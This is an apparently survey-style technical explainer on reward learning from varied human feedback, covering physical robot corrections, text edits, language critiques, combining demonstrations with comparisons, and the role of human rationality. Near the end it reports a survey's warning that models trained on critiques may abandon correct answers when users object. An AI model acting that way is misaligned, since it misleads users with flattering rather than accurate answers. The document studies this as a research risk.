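Suppose that if the person cares about the bag's shape, their two pushes score 2.0 and the best possible sequence scores 2.3. The two scores are close because nobody could have moved the bag without briefly deforming it. If the person cares only about the destination, the same pushes score 3.0, but the best sequence scores 4.5 because it involves no effort to restore the shape. The formula gives 0.74 for the first hypothesis and 0.22 for the second. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the shape matters rises to 77%.

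Finding the best sequence requires searching over the timing and force of every push. The software runs this search in advance for a set of candidate weights, so during the task it only has to score the pushes it observes.

Nine people physically corrected a real pair of robot arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each, and the robot had to identify the right reward among three candidates. It was correct 82% of the time when it used the whole sequence of corrections, but only 31% of the time, about chance, when it treated the corrections as independent. A method that used only the final path was correct 53% of the time, and it couldn't learn anything until the corrections ended.

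The task suits the new method unusually well because the person can't fix one problem without temporarily causing another. In an online simulation with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to steer, but much less accurate when there were two. Three candidates are also a small set, and a robot with many unknown weights would need a much larger library of precomputed scores.

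### What a push reveals and what it costs

A pairwise comparison can only show which of two available trajectories is better, while a push can vary continuously in force and point to a path that the robot never proposed. Suppose an owner's preferred height for the mug is equally likely to be any of 16 levels. Finding it with comparisons takes at least four questions, even if the owner never makes a mistake. If a push brings the mug to the right level or one of its two neighbors, each with equal probability, that push provides about 2.4 of the four bits needed to identify the level.

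Bajcsy and colleagues' update shifts the weights according to the direction and size of the change from the planned path to the bent one. It doesn't treat the point where the push ends as the ideal height, which makes sense because people who dislike the effort may stop early. If the person doesn't push, the two paths are the same and the weights don't change. In reward-rational choice, by contrast, leaving the robot alone can count as evidence.

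Physically correcting a robot makes different demands on a person than answering questions on a screen. The person has to be beside the robot, strong enough to move it and quick enough to act before the movement ends. They also have to notice the mistake themselves. Paid annotators working from home therefore can't push a robot's arm to correct it. Pushing is also impractical for a passenger in a moving car, although Jain and colleagues suggest that a car could learn from a person's steering.

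The robot's hardware also affects how people can correct it. Jain and colleagues used two robots, Baxter and PR2. Baxter's arms become almost weightless when someone holds the wrist. PR2 had no such mode, so its two users had to drag points in a simulator, which people found harder than moving a real arm. In the 2021 studies, the researchers deliberately left some resistance in the arm, because without it people couldn't feel where the robot was trying to go or whether it needed another correction.

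Some preferences are hard to express by pushing a robot. Losey and colleagues point out that their method of bending a path can't handle preferences about timing, such as wanting the robot to make the same movement more slowly near a child. Their studies also used only two or three features, all easy to understand. None of these studies compared pushes with pairwise comparisons for the same amount of a person's time, so they don't show which kind of feedback teaches a robot more per minute.

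### Pushes that no reward explains

All the updates so far assume that the robot's features include whatever the person is trying to change. Suppose the robot's only feature is the distance to the table, and its owner twists the arm to hold the mug upright. The twist also moves the hand up or down a little, so the robot changes its weight on that distance, although the owner was only trying to correct the mug's angle.

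In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) detect such cases by assigning a low β to a push much larger than the known features can explain. The 2022 study of feature traces later used the same test.

The earlier method doesn't learn the missing feature. Instead, it reduces the update when a push looks unexplained. To calibrate this, the researchers recorded pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. From these they estimated how likely each value of β is for explained and unexplained pushes. The robot then multiplies the usual change in weights by the probability, p, that it can explain the push:

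ω_new = ω_old + ηp[Φ(ξ_push) − Φ(ξ_plan)]

With a learning rate η of 1, a twist that changes the height feature by 0.4 changes the weight on height by only 0.04 if the robot's confidence p is 0.1. If p is 1, the weight changes by the full 0.4, as it would without p. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in other settings, a robot with low confidence could stop and ask what the person meant.

In a test of the method, 12 people corrected either the height or the angle of a cup held by a robot. The robot had the relevant feature in some tasks but not in others. When the feature was missing, reducing the update led to trajectories significantly closer to the desired ones. When the robot had the feature, the method performed about the same as ordinary learning. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding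 what they wanted. This is expected, because ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

The test can fail to detect a missing feature if a known one happens to change with it. In a related experiment with demonstrations, people kept a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of their paths also stayed away from a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

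A low β doesn't always mean that a feature is missing. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it at every moment, so the best path dropped straight down and stayed just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like poor performance under that definition. Twelve demonstrations together identified the right feature, but a single demonstration often didn't.

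Another approach relies less on features chosen in advance. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that earlier methods for combining several kinds of feedback needed either prior information about the person's possible tasks or reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Both requirements are obstacles when someone is standing beside the robot and expects it to respond.

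### Edits to a model's text

People also correct language models by editing their output. Suppose an assistant drafts an email, and the user shortens it, replaces "Dear Sir or Madam" with a first name and sends it. The edited version is probably better for this user than the draft, just as a robot's path after a person pushes it is probably better than the path it planned. Developers can use the two versions as a preference pair, with the edited version preferred.

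In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024), a language model compares a draft with the user's edited version and describes the user's apparent preference in words. When the user later asks for a similar document, the software retrieves descriptions from related cases and adds them to the prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, and the user can read the inferred preferences.

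The researchers measured the user's effort by edit distance, the number of pieces of text the user has to insert, delete or replace. In tests on summaries and emails, their method required less editing than the alternatives they tested. But another language model played the users, following preferences the researchers had written. Real users are probably less consistent and may leave flaws that don't seem worth fixing.

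The analogy with pushes holds best when the user makes a small improvement to a draft and keeps the rest. As in coactive learning, the edited text doesn't have to be the best possible. Edits can also cause unintended learning. If the user cuts a paragraph from an email because it contains a wrong date, the model may infer that they like short emails. An edit may also make sense only together with an earlier one, as when someone moves a sentence and then rewrites the one before it.

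Editing a draft takes no physical effort, and the text doesn't change while the user thinks, so the user doesn't have to act within a few seconds. The user also doesn't have to be physically present. Many people would correct the draft anyway before sending it, so the feedback may require no extra work.

This freedom makes some edits harder to interpret. A push bends a path whose start and end stay fixed, but a user can delete the whole draft and write something new. The result is closer to a demonstration than a correction, and the learner can infer little from the draft about which changes mattered. Edit distance is also a poor measure of change in meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small edit that reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. With a robot arm, a small change in the path usually means a small change in its features, so the difference between two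 paths is a reasonable guide to the weights.

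## Feedback in words

People can't easily push a robot's arm to show that it should move more slowly, but they can say so. They can also comment on a robot they only see on video. The difficulty is that researchers use "language feedback" for several kinds of utterance, and each is a different kind of evidence about the reward:

| Utterance | Example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pick up the spoon" | Trajectories that do this are better, on average, than ones that do something else |
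| Comparative remark | "Further from the stove" | A trajectory like this one, but further from the stove, would be better |
| Reason for a preference | "Because it kept away from the stove" | Distance from the stove contributed a lot to the choice between two trajectories |
| Critique | "You went right over the hot pan, so go around it" | This part of the trajectory lowered its value, and this change would help |
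| Praise or blame | "Well done" | The whole trajectory is above or below some standard |

An instruction leaves much of the reward unspecified. For example, someone who asks a robot arm for a spoon hasn't said whether it may pass over a hot pan to get it. Praise works like a rating with two labels and has the same weakness, which is that people's standards shift. Giving a reason provides the same evidence as picking a feature from a list, but the person can also name a feature that isn't on the list.

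A comparative remark such as "faster" applies only near the trajectory that prompted it. When a car is going 20 miles per hour, "faster" suggests that 25 would be better but not that 60 would, a limit that a single weight on speed can't represent.

### A shared space for trajectories and phrases

To use the feedback "further from the stove", a robot has to compare trajectories by their distance from the stove. An engineer can program that feature by hand. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to learn it from examples.

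Each example contains two trajectories, A and B, and a phrase that describes how B differs from A. The phrase doesn't express a preference. "Move faster" is a correct label whenever B is faster, even if nobody wants the robot to go faster.

One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ. T5, a language model with earlier training on general text, turns the phrase into a list of the same length, ψ. We can picture φ as a point and ψ as an arrow. Training adjusts the networks to reduce

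loss = −log σ(ψ·(φ_B − φ_A))

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is low when the arrow points from A toward B.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first for distance from the stove and the second for speed. (In practice, the numbers don't have such clear meanings.) If B is 0.6 further along the first axis than A, and the arrow for "further from the stove" is (1, 0), the loss is 0.44. If the arrow were (−1, 0), the loss would be 1.04, and training would tend to reverse the arrow.

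Additional penalties keep the points within a distance of 1 from the origin and the arrows about 1 unit long. An arrow's length is therefore a poor measure of how large a change the person wants. The robot would treat "a little further" and "much further" differently only if their arrows pointed in different directions.

Yang and colleagues first trained the trajectory network alone, then together with T5. On new examples from two simulated environments, the arrow pointed the right way 84.9% and 82.9% of the time. When they left T5 unchanged throughout, these figures fell to about 76% and 73%.

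The robot can use this space to improve a trajectory directly. It searches a fixed set for the trajectory whose difference from the current one best matches the arrow, shows it to the person and waits for the next remark. In 100 simulated runs with 15 remarks each, the trajectories improved but didn't reach the best possible reward. Each step uses only the latest remark, so a robot that has moved away from the stove may come close again when the person asks for more speed, and it can end up alternating between good but imperfect trajectories.

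### From a remark to a reward

To remember earlier remarks, the robot has to learn a reward from them. After each remark, the method constructs an imaginary improved trajectory by adding the arrow to the point for the trajectory the person saw:

φ_improved = φ_shown + ψ

The robot never has to perform the improved trajectory. A neural network assigns a reward to every point in the space, and the Bradley-Terry model treats the remark as a comparison in which the improved trajectory was preferred.

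The person could also have asked for a different change. Yang and colleagues assume that the change they did ask for would help more. The software therefore samples k other phrases, adds each one's arrow to the same starting point, and trains the reward to prefer the requested change to these alternatives:

loss = −log P(improved over shown) − (1/k) Σ log P(improved over alternative)

Suppose one person gives distance from the stove a weight of 3 and speed a weight of 1, and another has those weights swapped. Both would like more distance, so the first part of the loss barely distinguishes them. It gives "further from the stove" a probability of 95% for the first person and 73% for the second. The second part, which compares that phrase with the alternative "faster", gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. If both people were equally likely beforehand, the first part alone would raise the probability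 that the feedback came from the first person to 57%, and both parts together would raise it to 91%.

The second part of the loss can also mislead the learner, because people tend to mention what is most wrong with the trajectory they have just seen. Someone who cares most about avoiding the stove may still say "faster" after a slow trajectory that stayed well away from it. With a linear reward, the original trajectory cancels out of both parts of the loss, so the learner would give speed more weight than distance from the stove. A neural network can avoid this mistake in principle, because the value it gives to a change can depend on the original trajectory.

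### Simulations and a kitchen study

In one simulated environment, a robot arm picked up a cube near a bottle, and in the other it pressed a button. The researchers wrote short lists of phrases about features such as height and speed, and GPT-3.5 expanded them to 629 sentences for the first environment and 660 for the second. They compared learning from remarks with learning from pairwise comparisons, using three simulated labelers per environment and three runs for each.

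When the labelers added remarks, the learner needed fewer queries to predict their preferences and found the best trajectory sooner, especially in the button task. Leaving out either part of the loss made the results worse. But the labelers drew their remarks from the same collection of sentences, and each remark referred to one known feature, so the test did not include the vagueness of ordinary speech.

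Ten people then taught a real WidowX arm to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan on the stove. They gave 20 comparative remarks and answered 20 pairwise comparisons. For each remark, they watched one trajectory and typed what should change, and for each comparison, they watched two and picked one. The trajectories were chosen at random. Half of the people started with remarks and half with comparisons. After every five queries, they rated the best trajectory under the learned reward.

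Averaged over the attributes in the study's survey, the language method scored 23.9% higher. Each query also took 11.3% less time, including the typing. Ratings of the robot's trajectories over the whole session were significantly higher with remarks, although they dipped between the fifth and tenth query. The participants' answers about the formats themselves were mixed:

| Participants who found the format | Remarks | Comparisons |
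|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The time saved probably comes from watching one movement instead of two. Suppose each movement lasts 10 seconds and a comparison takes 25 seconds, including 5 to pick a winner. A remark would then take about 22 seconds, including 12 to think and type. Remarks should save more time when the movements are long, and might save none when they are short.

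The study has other limits besides its size. Choosing the pairs by information gain would probably have made the comparisons more useful, though active selection might have improved the remarks too. The researchers told participants that the robot should get the spoon and avoid the pan, so mainly the speed was a matter of personal taste. The robot can interpret only remarks about objects that appeared in its training data.

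### Changing the next action or changing the reward

Many systems that accept spoken or written corrections change what the robot does without learning a reward. Yang and colleagues describe two of them. In *No, to the Right* (2023), by Cui and colleagues, a person and a robot arm share control, and the person corrects the arm in words while it moves. In *Yell at Your Robot* (2024), Shi and colleagues taught a robot to follow corrective commands by imitating recorded actions, and used the corrections to improve its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

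Suppose a robot arm is about to pass over a stove on its right, and someone says "to the left". The robot could learn to go left, or it could learn a reward for keeping away from the stove. Either way, it can move left this time. If the stove is on the left the next day, a robot that has learned to go left moves toward it, while one that has learned the reward goes right. But the speaker didn't mention the stove, so a robot that learns a reward has to infer the reason for the correction. If the reason is a glass that someone will soon clear away, it may be better to change only the next movement.

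*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) studies the use of a single sentence to correct a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and text into movements. The model's parameters stay frozen, so the correction can last only as long as the sentence remains in the model's input.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses corrections to change which features the reward can depend on. A language model adds a missing feature, broadens an overly specific one, or hides an irrelevant one. For example, "mind the tablet too" could broaden "distance from the laptop" to "distance from electronics". The robot then learns the weights of the edited features from demonstrations, so the person doesn't have to state them.

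### The information in "be more careful"

Remarks have no fixed ceiling in bits, but in practice their limit depends on how many meanings the learner can tell apart. In the cube task, the simulated labelers asked for more or less of one of five features, which makes ten meanings. Each remark could therefore carry at most 3.3 bits, even though the labelers had 629 sentences to choose from.

Misreading a remark further reduces the information it provides. If a system confuses "higher" with "lower" 15% of the time, which is about the error rate of Yang and colleagues' networks, a remark that should provide one bit of information about which one the person wants provides only 0.39 bits.

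Some remarks are ambiguous even to other people. In the spoon task, "be more careful" could mean that the arm should move more slowly, stay further from the pan or grip the spoon more securely. Suppose the learner thinks the person is equally likely to want any one of six changes: more or less speed, distance from the pan or grip security. "Slower" identifies one of the six, so it provides 2.6 bits. "Be more careful" leaves three possibilities, so it provides one bit, no more than a perfectly reliable pairwise comparison.

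A method that turns every phrase into one arrow can't represent three separate meanings. If the arrow for "be more careful" lies close to the one for "slower", the robot slows down, and in this example it is wrong two times out of three. It would also be too confident, because it treats one bit of evidence as 2.6. A more cautious learner would consider every meaning m:

P(remark | ω) = Σ P(remark | m) P(m | ω)

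The trajectory can help narrow down what "be more careful" means. Suppose the person gives all three features a weight of 5, and the movement fell short of what they wanted by 0.1 in slowness, 0.8 in distance from the pan and 0.3 in security of grip. Under the rule that Yang and colleagues used for their simulated labelers, there is a 90% probability that the person means the distance from the pan, 7% that they mean the grip and 3% that they mean the speed. But Yang and colleagues' language network processes the phrase without the trajectory, so it produces the same vector whether the arm has just moved quickly or slowly.

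If the meaning is still unclear, the robot can ask whether the person meant the speed, the pan or the grip. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a robot that named the unclear features before requesting demonstrations recovered the reward significantly better than one that asked at random or collected demonstrations passively. However, a follow-up question takes more of the person's time, so a vague remark that needs one may take longer than a comparison.

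Even a clear remark requires the person to notice a fault and find words for it. This may be why participants in the kitchen study found comparisons more convenient. The time they needed also varied more for remarks than for comparisons.

### Training language models on human critiques

A language model can read a critique directly, so researchers don't have to build a shared space for responses and phrases. They can give the model its own response together with the critique and ask for a better version. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, turned this into a training method with three steps:

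1. A model writes 20 revisions of a summary, using a critique written by a person.
2. Software picks the revision whose meaning is most similar to the critique.
3. Training teaches a model to produce such revisions directly from the original post, without a critique.

In one study, the researchers themselves wrote critiques of 100 summaries of Reddit posts. After GPT-3 was trained on summaries revised using these critiques, evaluators preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% after training on the unrevised summaries. The test covered only 100 posts, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and did not include a model trained on pairwise comparisons.

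*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) included that comparison. For each of 5,000 posts, a hired annotator described the most important fault of one summary, chose between two others and wrote an ideal summary. Data collection and evaluation cost $40,000. A language model now chose the revision that best followed the critique, because the annotators' critiques were more varied and choosing by similarity in meaning no longer yielded good revisions. Evaluators preferred the new human-written summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time, which made the new ones a harder standard.

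| Model | Preferred to human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, without further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions based on critiques | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The reward model in the last row learned from the pairwise comparisons. Using it to choose the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned model gave better results than any of the three kinds of training. So critiques alone did worse than comparisons in this study, but adding them to comparisons produced the best summaries. The methods didn't use equal computation, since the reward model chose from 64 summaries and the trained models wrote one.

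The critiques also accounted for only part of the revisions' improvement. Evaluators preferred revised summaries to the originals 59.4% of the time when the model had no critique, and 63.9% when it had one. Choosing the best of five revisions raised the rate to 69.1%.

### Feedback and edit models

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques on a much larger scale, from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each response, beginning with a fixed phrase that rated it from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They weren't allowed to use language models. Other annotators then edited responses to address the critiques. The datasets contain critiques of 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461.

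The researchers trained one model to write critiques and another to make edits. When a user asks a question, a third model writes a draft, the feedback model, which learned from human examples, criticizes it, and the edit model revises it. This process raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to difficult prompts. A stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, improved from 85.0 to 87.0.

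The researchers also trained an edit model that never received critiques, to test whether they mattered. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, while the version with critiques scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without critiques scored higher, at 67.4 against 64.4. This suggests that critiques help when a response has specific faults that are hard to find, but the Arena Hard difference is only 1.9 points, and each score has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points.

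A simpler way to use extra computation when generating a response is to have a reward model choose the best of many drafts. With 16 drafts, this raised the stronger model's score to 88.5. Writing 8 drafts, revising each with up to 16 critiques and then having the reward model choose the best reached 91.0 with a similar amount of generated text. Here again, critiques supplemented the reward model's scores. In a small test with people, the revised system's response was better on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21.

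### Human critiques for reward models

Reward models can also learn from written critiques. A generative reward model writes a comparison of two responses before choosing one. Developers usually train it by rewarding correct choices, but with only two options, the model can choose correctly for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such models' explanations with human critiques from HelpSteer3. The rate of flawed explanations for correct choices was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for one smaller reward model.

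One method gives a reward of 1 for a correct choice, plus a bonus if the main points of the explanation match those of the human critique. A wrong choice gets no reward, however good the explanation is. A second model learns to predict the bonus for the many examples that have no human critique.

With a seven-billion-parameter model, the bonus raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports averages of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points. The researchers then trained a chatbot with each reward model. Four language models judged the two versions, and on average they preferred the one trained with the critique-based reward in 52% of cases and the other in 39%.

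This method reduces each critique to a yes-or-no bonus. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of its content by turning it into a list of points that a good explanation should cover. If an explanation gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three points right, one missing and one wrong, the score is 0.67. Li and colleagues used 12,000 examples with human critiques from HelpSteer3, and a model trained on them wrote lists of points for 48,000 more examples that had only a preference label. When every attempt at an example chooses the wrong response, the list also guides a new attempt without revealing the answer. They report better results on all seven benchmarks than with preference labels alone or with the yes-or-no bonus.

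### Critiques written by models

Human critiques are expensive, so much recent work uses critiques from a larger language model. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with critiques from Qwen3-235B, a model about 29 times its size. Llama answers a question, reads a critique and answers again. In one method, called self-distillation, training teaches it to give a successful second answer immediately. In the other, called feedback modeling, it also learns to predict the critique. The table shows the quality of its first answers, for which it never sees a critique:

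| Task | Rewards only | Critiques shown, but only rewards used for training | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, from 1 to 10) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench (from 1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

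Showing the model critiques didn't help much on most tasks unless training also used them. Self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The gains in mathematics were small, and some of the improvement may come from knowledge in the larger model's critiques, which Llama didn't have access to when trained with rewards alone.

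These critiques also contain no direct evidence about what people want. That hardly matters for a logic puzzle, which has a correct answer, but it matters for stories. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 stands in for the expert who criticizes and scores short stories. Its scores varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100 when it graded the same task repeatedly. Even perfectly consistent scores would show what the model favors, and readers might disagree.

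Some methods keep the feedback text as an input during training, so the model learns which responses go with which comments. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, credits Luo and colleagues with formalizing this approach in 2025. The approach preserves everything in the critique, but the survey warns that a model trained this way may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong. Such a model might give up a correct answer because a user objects.

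Researchers still disagree about whether models can fully replace human critics. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that they can't, and compares revisions made with and without users' feedback. However, a language model judged whether the revised responses were better than the originals, and the two annotators who checked the process couldn't guarantee that the revisions hadn't made anything worse.

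## Comparing and combining the types

A designer with a few hours of someone's time must choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Most studies can't show which kind is best because each tests one new format against pairwise comparisons, using its own tasks and features. A few studies test several kinds in the same setup, but most of those simulate the labelers.

### Six kinds of feedback from simulated labelers

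Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained neural reward models on six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. In six of these, a jointed figure learns to run, walk, hop or swim. The others are a robot-arm task and three driving tasks. The researchers first trained expert policies on the true reward and saved copies at 20 points during training. They took clips of up to 50 steps from these copies, so the clips ranged from clumsy to skilled. Software then labeled them:

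| Feedback | How the software produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of true rewards into ten equal bands and scored each clip from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Picked the clip with the higher true reward, skipping nearly equal pairs |
| Demonstration | Recorded what an expert policy did |
| Correction | Restarted an expert from the clip's first state and kept the new attempt if it earned more |
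| Description | Grouped similar moments from all the clips and reported each group's average reward |
| Descriptive comparison | Picked the group of moments with the higher average reward |

Each kind of feedback came in sets of 10,000 items. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best in the swimming task. In three environments, policies trained on some kinds of feedback matched the experts. Other kinds of feedback equaled or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments, which Metz and colleagues say challenges the assumption that comparisons are the best choice.

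The success of descriptions would be hard to reproduce with human labelers. The simulated labeler gave the exact average reward for a group of single moments, so the model didn't have to work out which part of a clip accounted for the score. A person would have to read 10,000 lists of joint angles, speeds and motor commands and assign a number to each. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions in the real world would be difficult.

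They then added noise, scaled to the range of values for each kind of feedback. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those learned from descriptions. Rewards learned from demonstrations agreed less with the true reward even before noise was added, but noise changed them less. Noise affected the policies less consistently. Moderate noise sometimes improved them, especially with corrections, perhaps because it kept the model from fitting tiny differences between almost identical clips. In one environment, a humanoid figure trained on rewards that agreed poorly with the true one learned to move nearly as well as the experts.

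Giving every type of feedback comparable noise simplifies the experiment, but people probably don't make equally large errors when they rate, compare and demonstrate. The noise in comparisons also mostly affected close pairs, so it didn't represent misclicks and misunderstandings. Metz and colleagues note both limits and call for studies that measure the errors people actually make.

They combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of the six reward models, with or without extra weight for the more certain models. In the HalfCheetah environment, where a two-legged figure runs, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. In the Walker2d environment, it did no better than the average single kind, possibly because one bad source can cancel the benefit of several good ones. An earlier HalfCheetah trial suggests this explanation. Every pair of feedback types that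 left out corrections, the weakest type there, did better than either type alone, while larger mixtures that included corrections did relatively poorly.

### Demonstrations first, questions second

Averaging finished reward models combines the sources at the last possible moment. DemPref, the method in the 2020 article by Bıyık and colleagues, combines them in a single belief about the weights ω. The person first demonstrates the task a few times, and the learner turns the demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_L into a starting belief:

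P(ω | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β_D ω·[Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξ_L)]) P(ω)

Here β_D is a rationality coefficient for demonstrations alone. The formula leaves out the sum over every other trajectory the person could have shown, which the full choice model includes. The robot then asks comparison questions, chosen by information gain, and updates this belief after each answer.

If the passenger who is equally likely to be assertive or defensive demonstrates drive A, which overtakes, the probability that they are assertive rises from 50% to 86% with β_D = 5, but only to 54% with β_D = 0.5. Suppose this passenger drives assertively but wants a calmer ride, as many of the students in Basu, Yang and colleagues' study did. When asked to compare the two drives, they choose B, which stays behind. With β = 5 for comparisons, the probability of "assertive" then falls to 57% if β_D was 5, and to 21% if it was 0.5.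 A robot that sets β_D too high therefore needs more questions to correct its estimate.

More demonstrations can make this worse. The formula treats them as independent evidence, but a habit that affects one demonstration will probably affect the others too. With β_D = 5, three demonstrations of the same overtaking habit raise the probability of "assertive" to 99.5%.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot using both demonstrations and answers to its questions should collect the demonstrations first. The person would give the same demonstrations in either order, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen them. If it asked first, it would ask about some things it was about to learn from the demonstrations. The argument would weaken if answering questions changed how people demonstrate, for example by drawing their attention to the robot's speed.

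The researchers tested DemPref in several simulated environments and in two user studies with a Fetch robot arm. They report that the combination learned rewards more efficiently than either source alone or methods that used the sources in a different order, and that users preferred it.

### A teacher who makes no mistakes

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026), Larian, Lin and colleagues studied how many comparisons one demonstration is worth, using a simulated teacher who knows the true reward and never errs. The field is called machine teaching because the teacher, rather than the learner, selects the examples and tries to convey the reward with as few as possible.

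The researchers measured how much of the space of possible weights remained after 1 to 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback. In a small grid with two features, demonstrations left the least for every amount of feedback, followed by comparisons, corrections and off-switch presses. A comparison gives one inequality on the weights, while a demonstration gives one for each action the teacher could have taken instead at each step. A ten-step demonstration with four possible actions per step therefore gives up to 30 inequalities, although many overlap.

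A single demonstration narrowed the possible weights to a small region, and further demonstrations changed little. Comparisons needed about 15 to 20 queries to narrow them as much. Corrections and off-switch presses still left large regions after 20, because repeated answers ruled out mostly the same weights.

With unlimited feedback, the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest region. Larian and colleagues prove this from what each kind of feedback can express. A demonstration shows that the best trajectory beats others from the same starting point, but it can't show how two mediocre trajectories compare. A comparison can rank any two trajectories, even two with different starting points, so a complete set of comparisons contains all the information the other kinds could provide. This agrees with DemPref's order, in which demonstrations give a rough estimate of the reward and questions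 then refine it.

Sometimes no amount of feedback is enough, because the environment never raises the relevant question. If every training road has a single lane, neither demonstrations nor comparisons can show which lane a passenger prefers. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this and propose a method that works in two stages:

1. List every inequality about ω that feedback could reveal in any training environment. Select the environment that reveals the most, then the one that adds the most to it, until the list is covered.
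2. Within the selected environments, select pieces of feedback in the same way.

They tested the method on two families of 50 small maps, one a plain grid and the other with lava to avoid. They kept ten maps of each family out of training. On these, the learned rewards led to zero regret in the plain grid and almost none in the lava maps, while the same number of randomly chosen pieces of feedback left clearly more. The method used the following average number of maps for teaching:

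| Feedback | Plain grid | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Presses of the off switch | 5.8 | 12.0 |

How useful a type was also depended on how the researchers selected the queries. When they chose feedback at random in the lava maps, off-switch feedback was more informative than comparisons. Presses occurred just before the agent entered the lava, and the lava was the most important thing to learn about, while two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

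A real teacher can't use this method directly, because choosing the feedback requires knowing the true weights. The method also assumes perfect answers, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work. Their results therefore show what a learner could gain from each kind of feedback if people made no mistakes.

### When the better type depends on β

How often people make mistakes can change which type of feedback is most informative. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) compared demonstrations, comparisons and presses of the off switch on small simulated maps. They first gave all three the same rationality level, β, where a higher value means fewer mistakes. The best demonstration query provided the most information when β was high, but the best comparison did when β was low.

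A small example shows why. Suppose there are four kinds of passenger, all equally likely, and 100 possible drives. Each kind of passenger has a different favorite drive, worth 1 to them, and values every other drive at 0. The remaining 96 drives are nobody's favorite. In a demonstration, the passenger can produce any of the 100. In a comparison, the car shows two of the four favorites. One answer then provides this much information about which kind of passenger is in the car:

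| | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.01 bits | 1.12 bits |
| One comparison | 0.08 bits | 0.47 bits |

At β = 5, passengers demonstrate their favorite drive 60% of the time, and this identifies them much better than a choice between two drives could. At β = 1, they do so less than 3% of the time, and most of their demonstrations are among the 96 uninformative drives. A comparison excludes those drives, so at β = 1 it is about eight times as informative as a demonstration, even though the passenger is equally reliable in both formats.

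In practice, β also differs between formats. In Basu, Singhal and Dragan's pilot, even two kinds of comparison gave very different estimates of β. Yet Ghosal and colleagues note that researchers often use the same value, such as 1, for every format.

A wrong β harms both the learner's choice of question and its interpretation of the answer. Suppose β is 1 for demonstrations, but the car assumes 5. It asks for a demonstration, expecting 1.12 bits of information but getting only 0.01. If the passenger produces one of the four favorites, the car becomes 98% sure that this is the one they like, when the correct probability is 48%.

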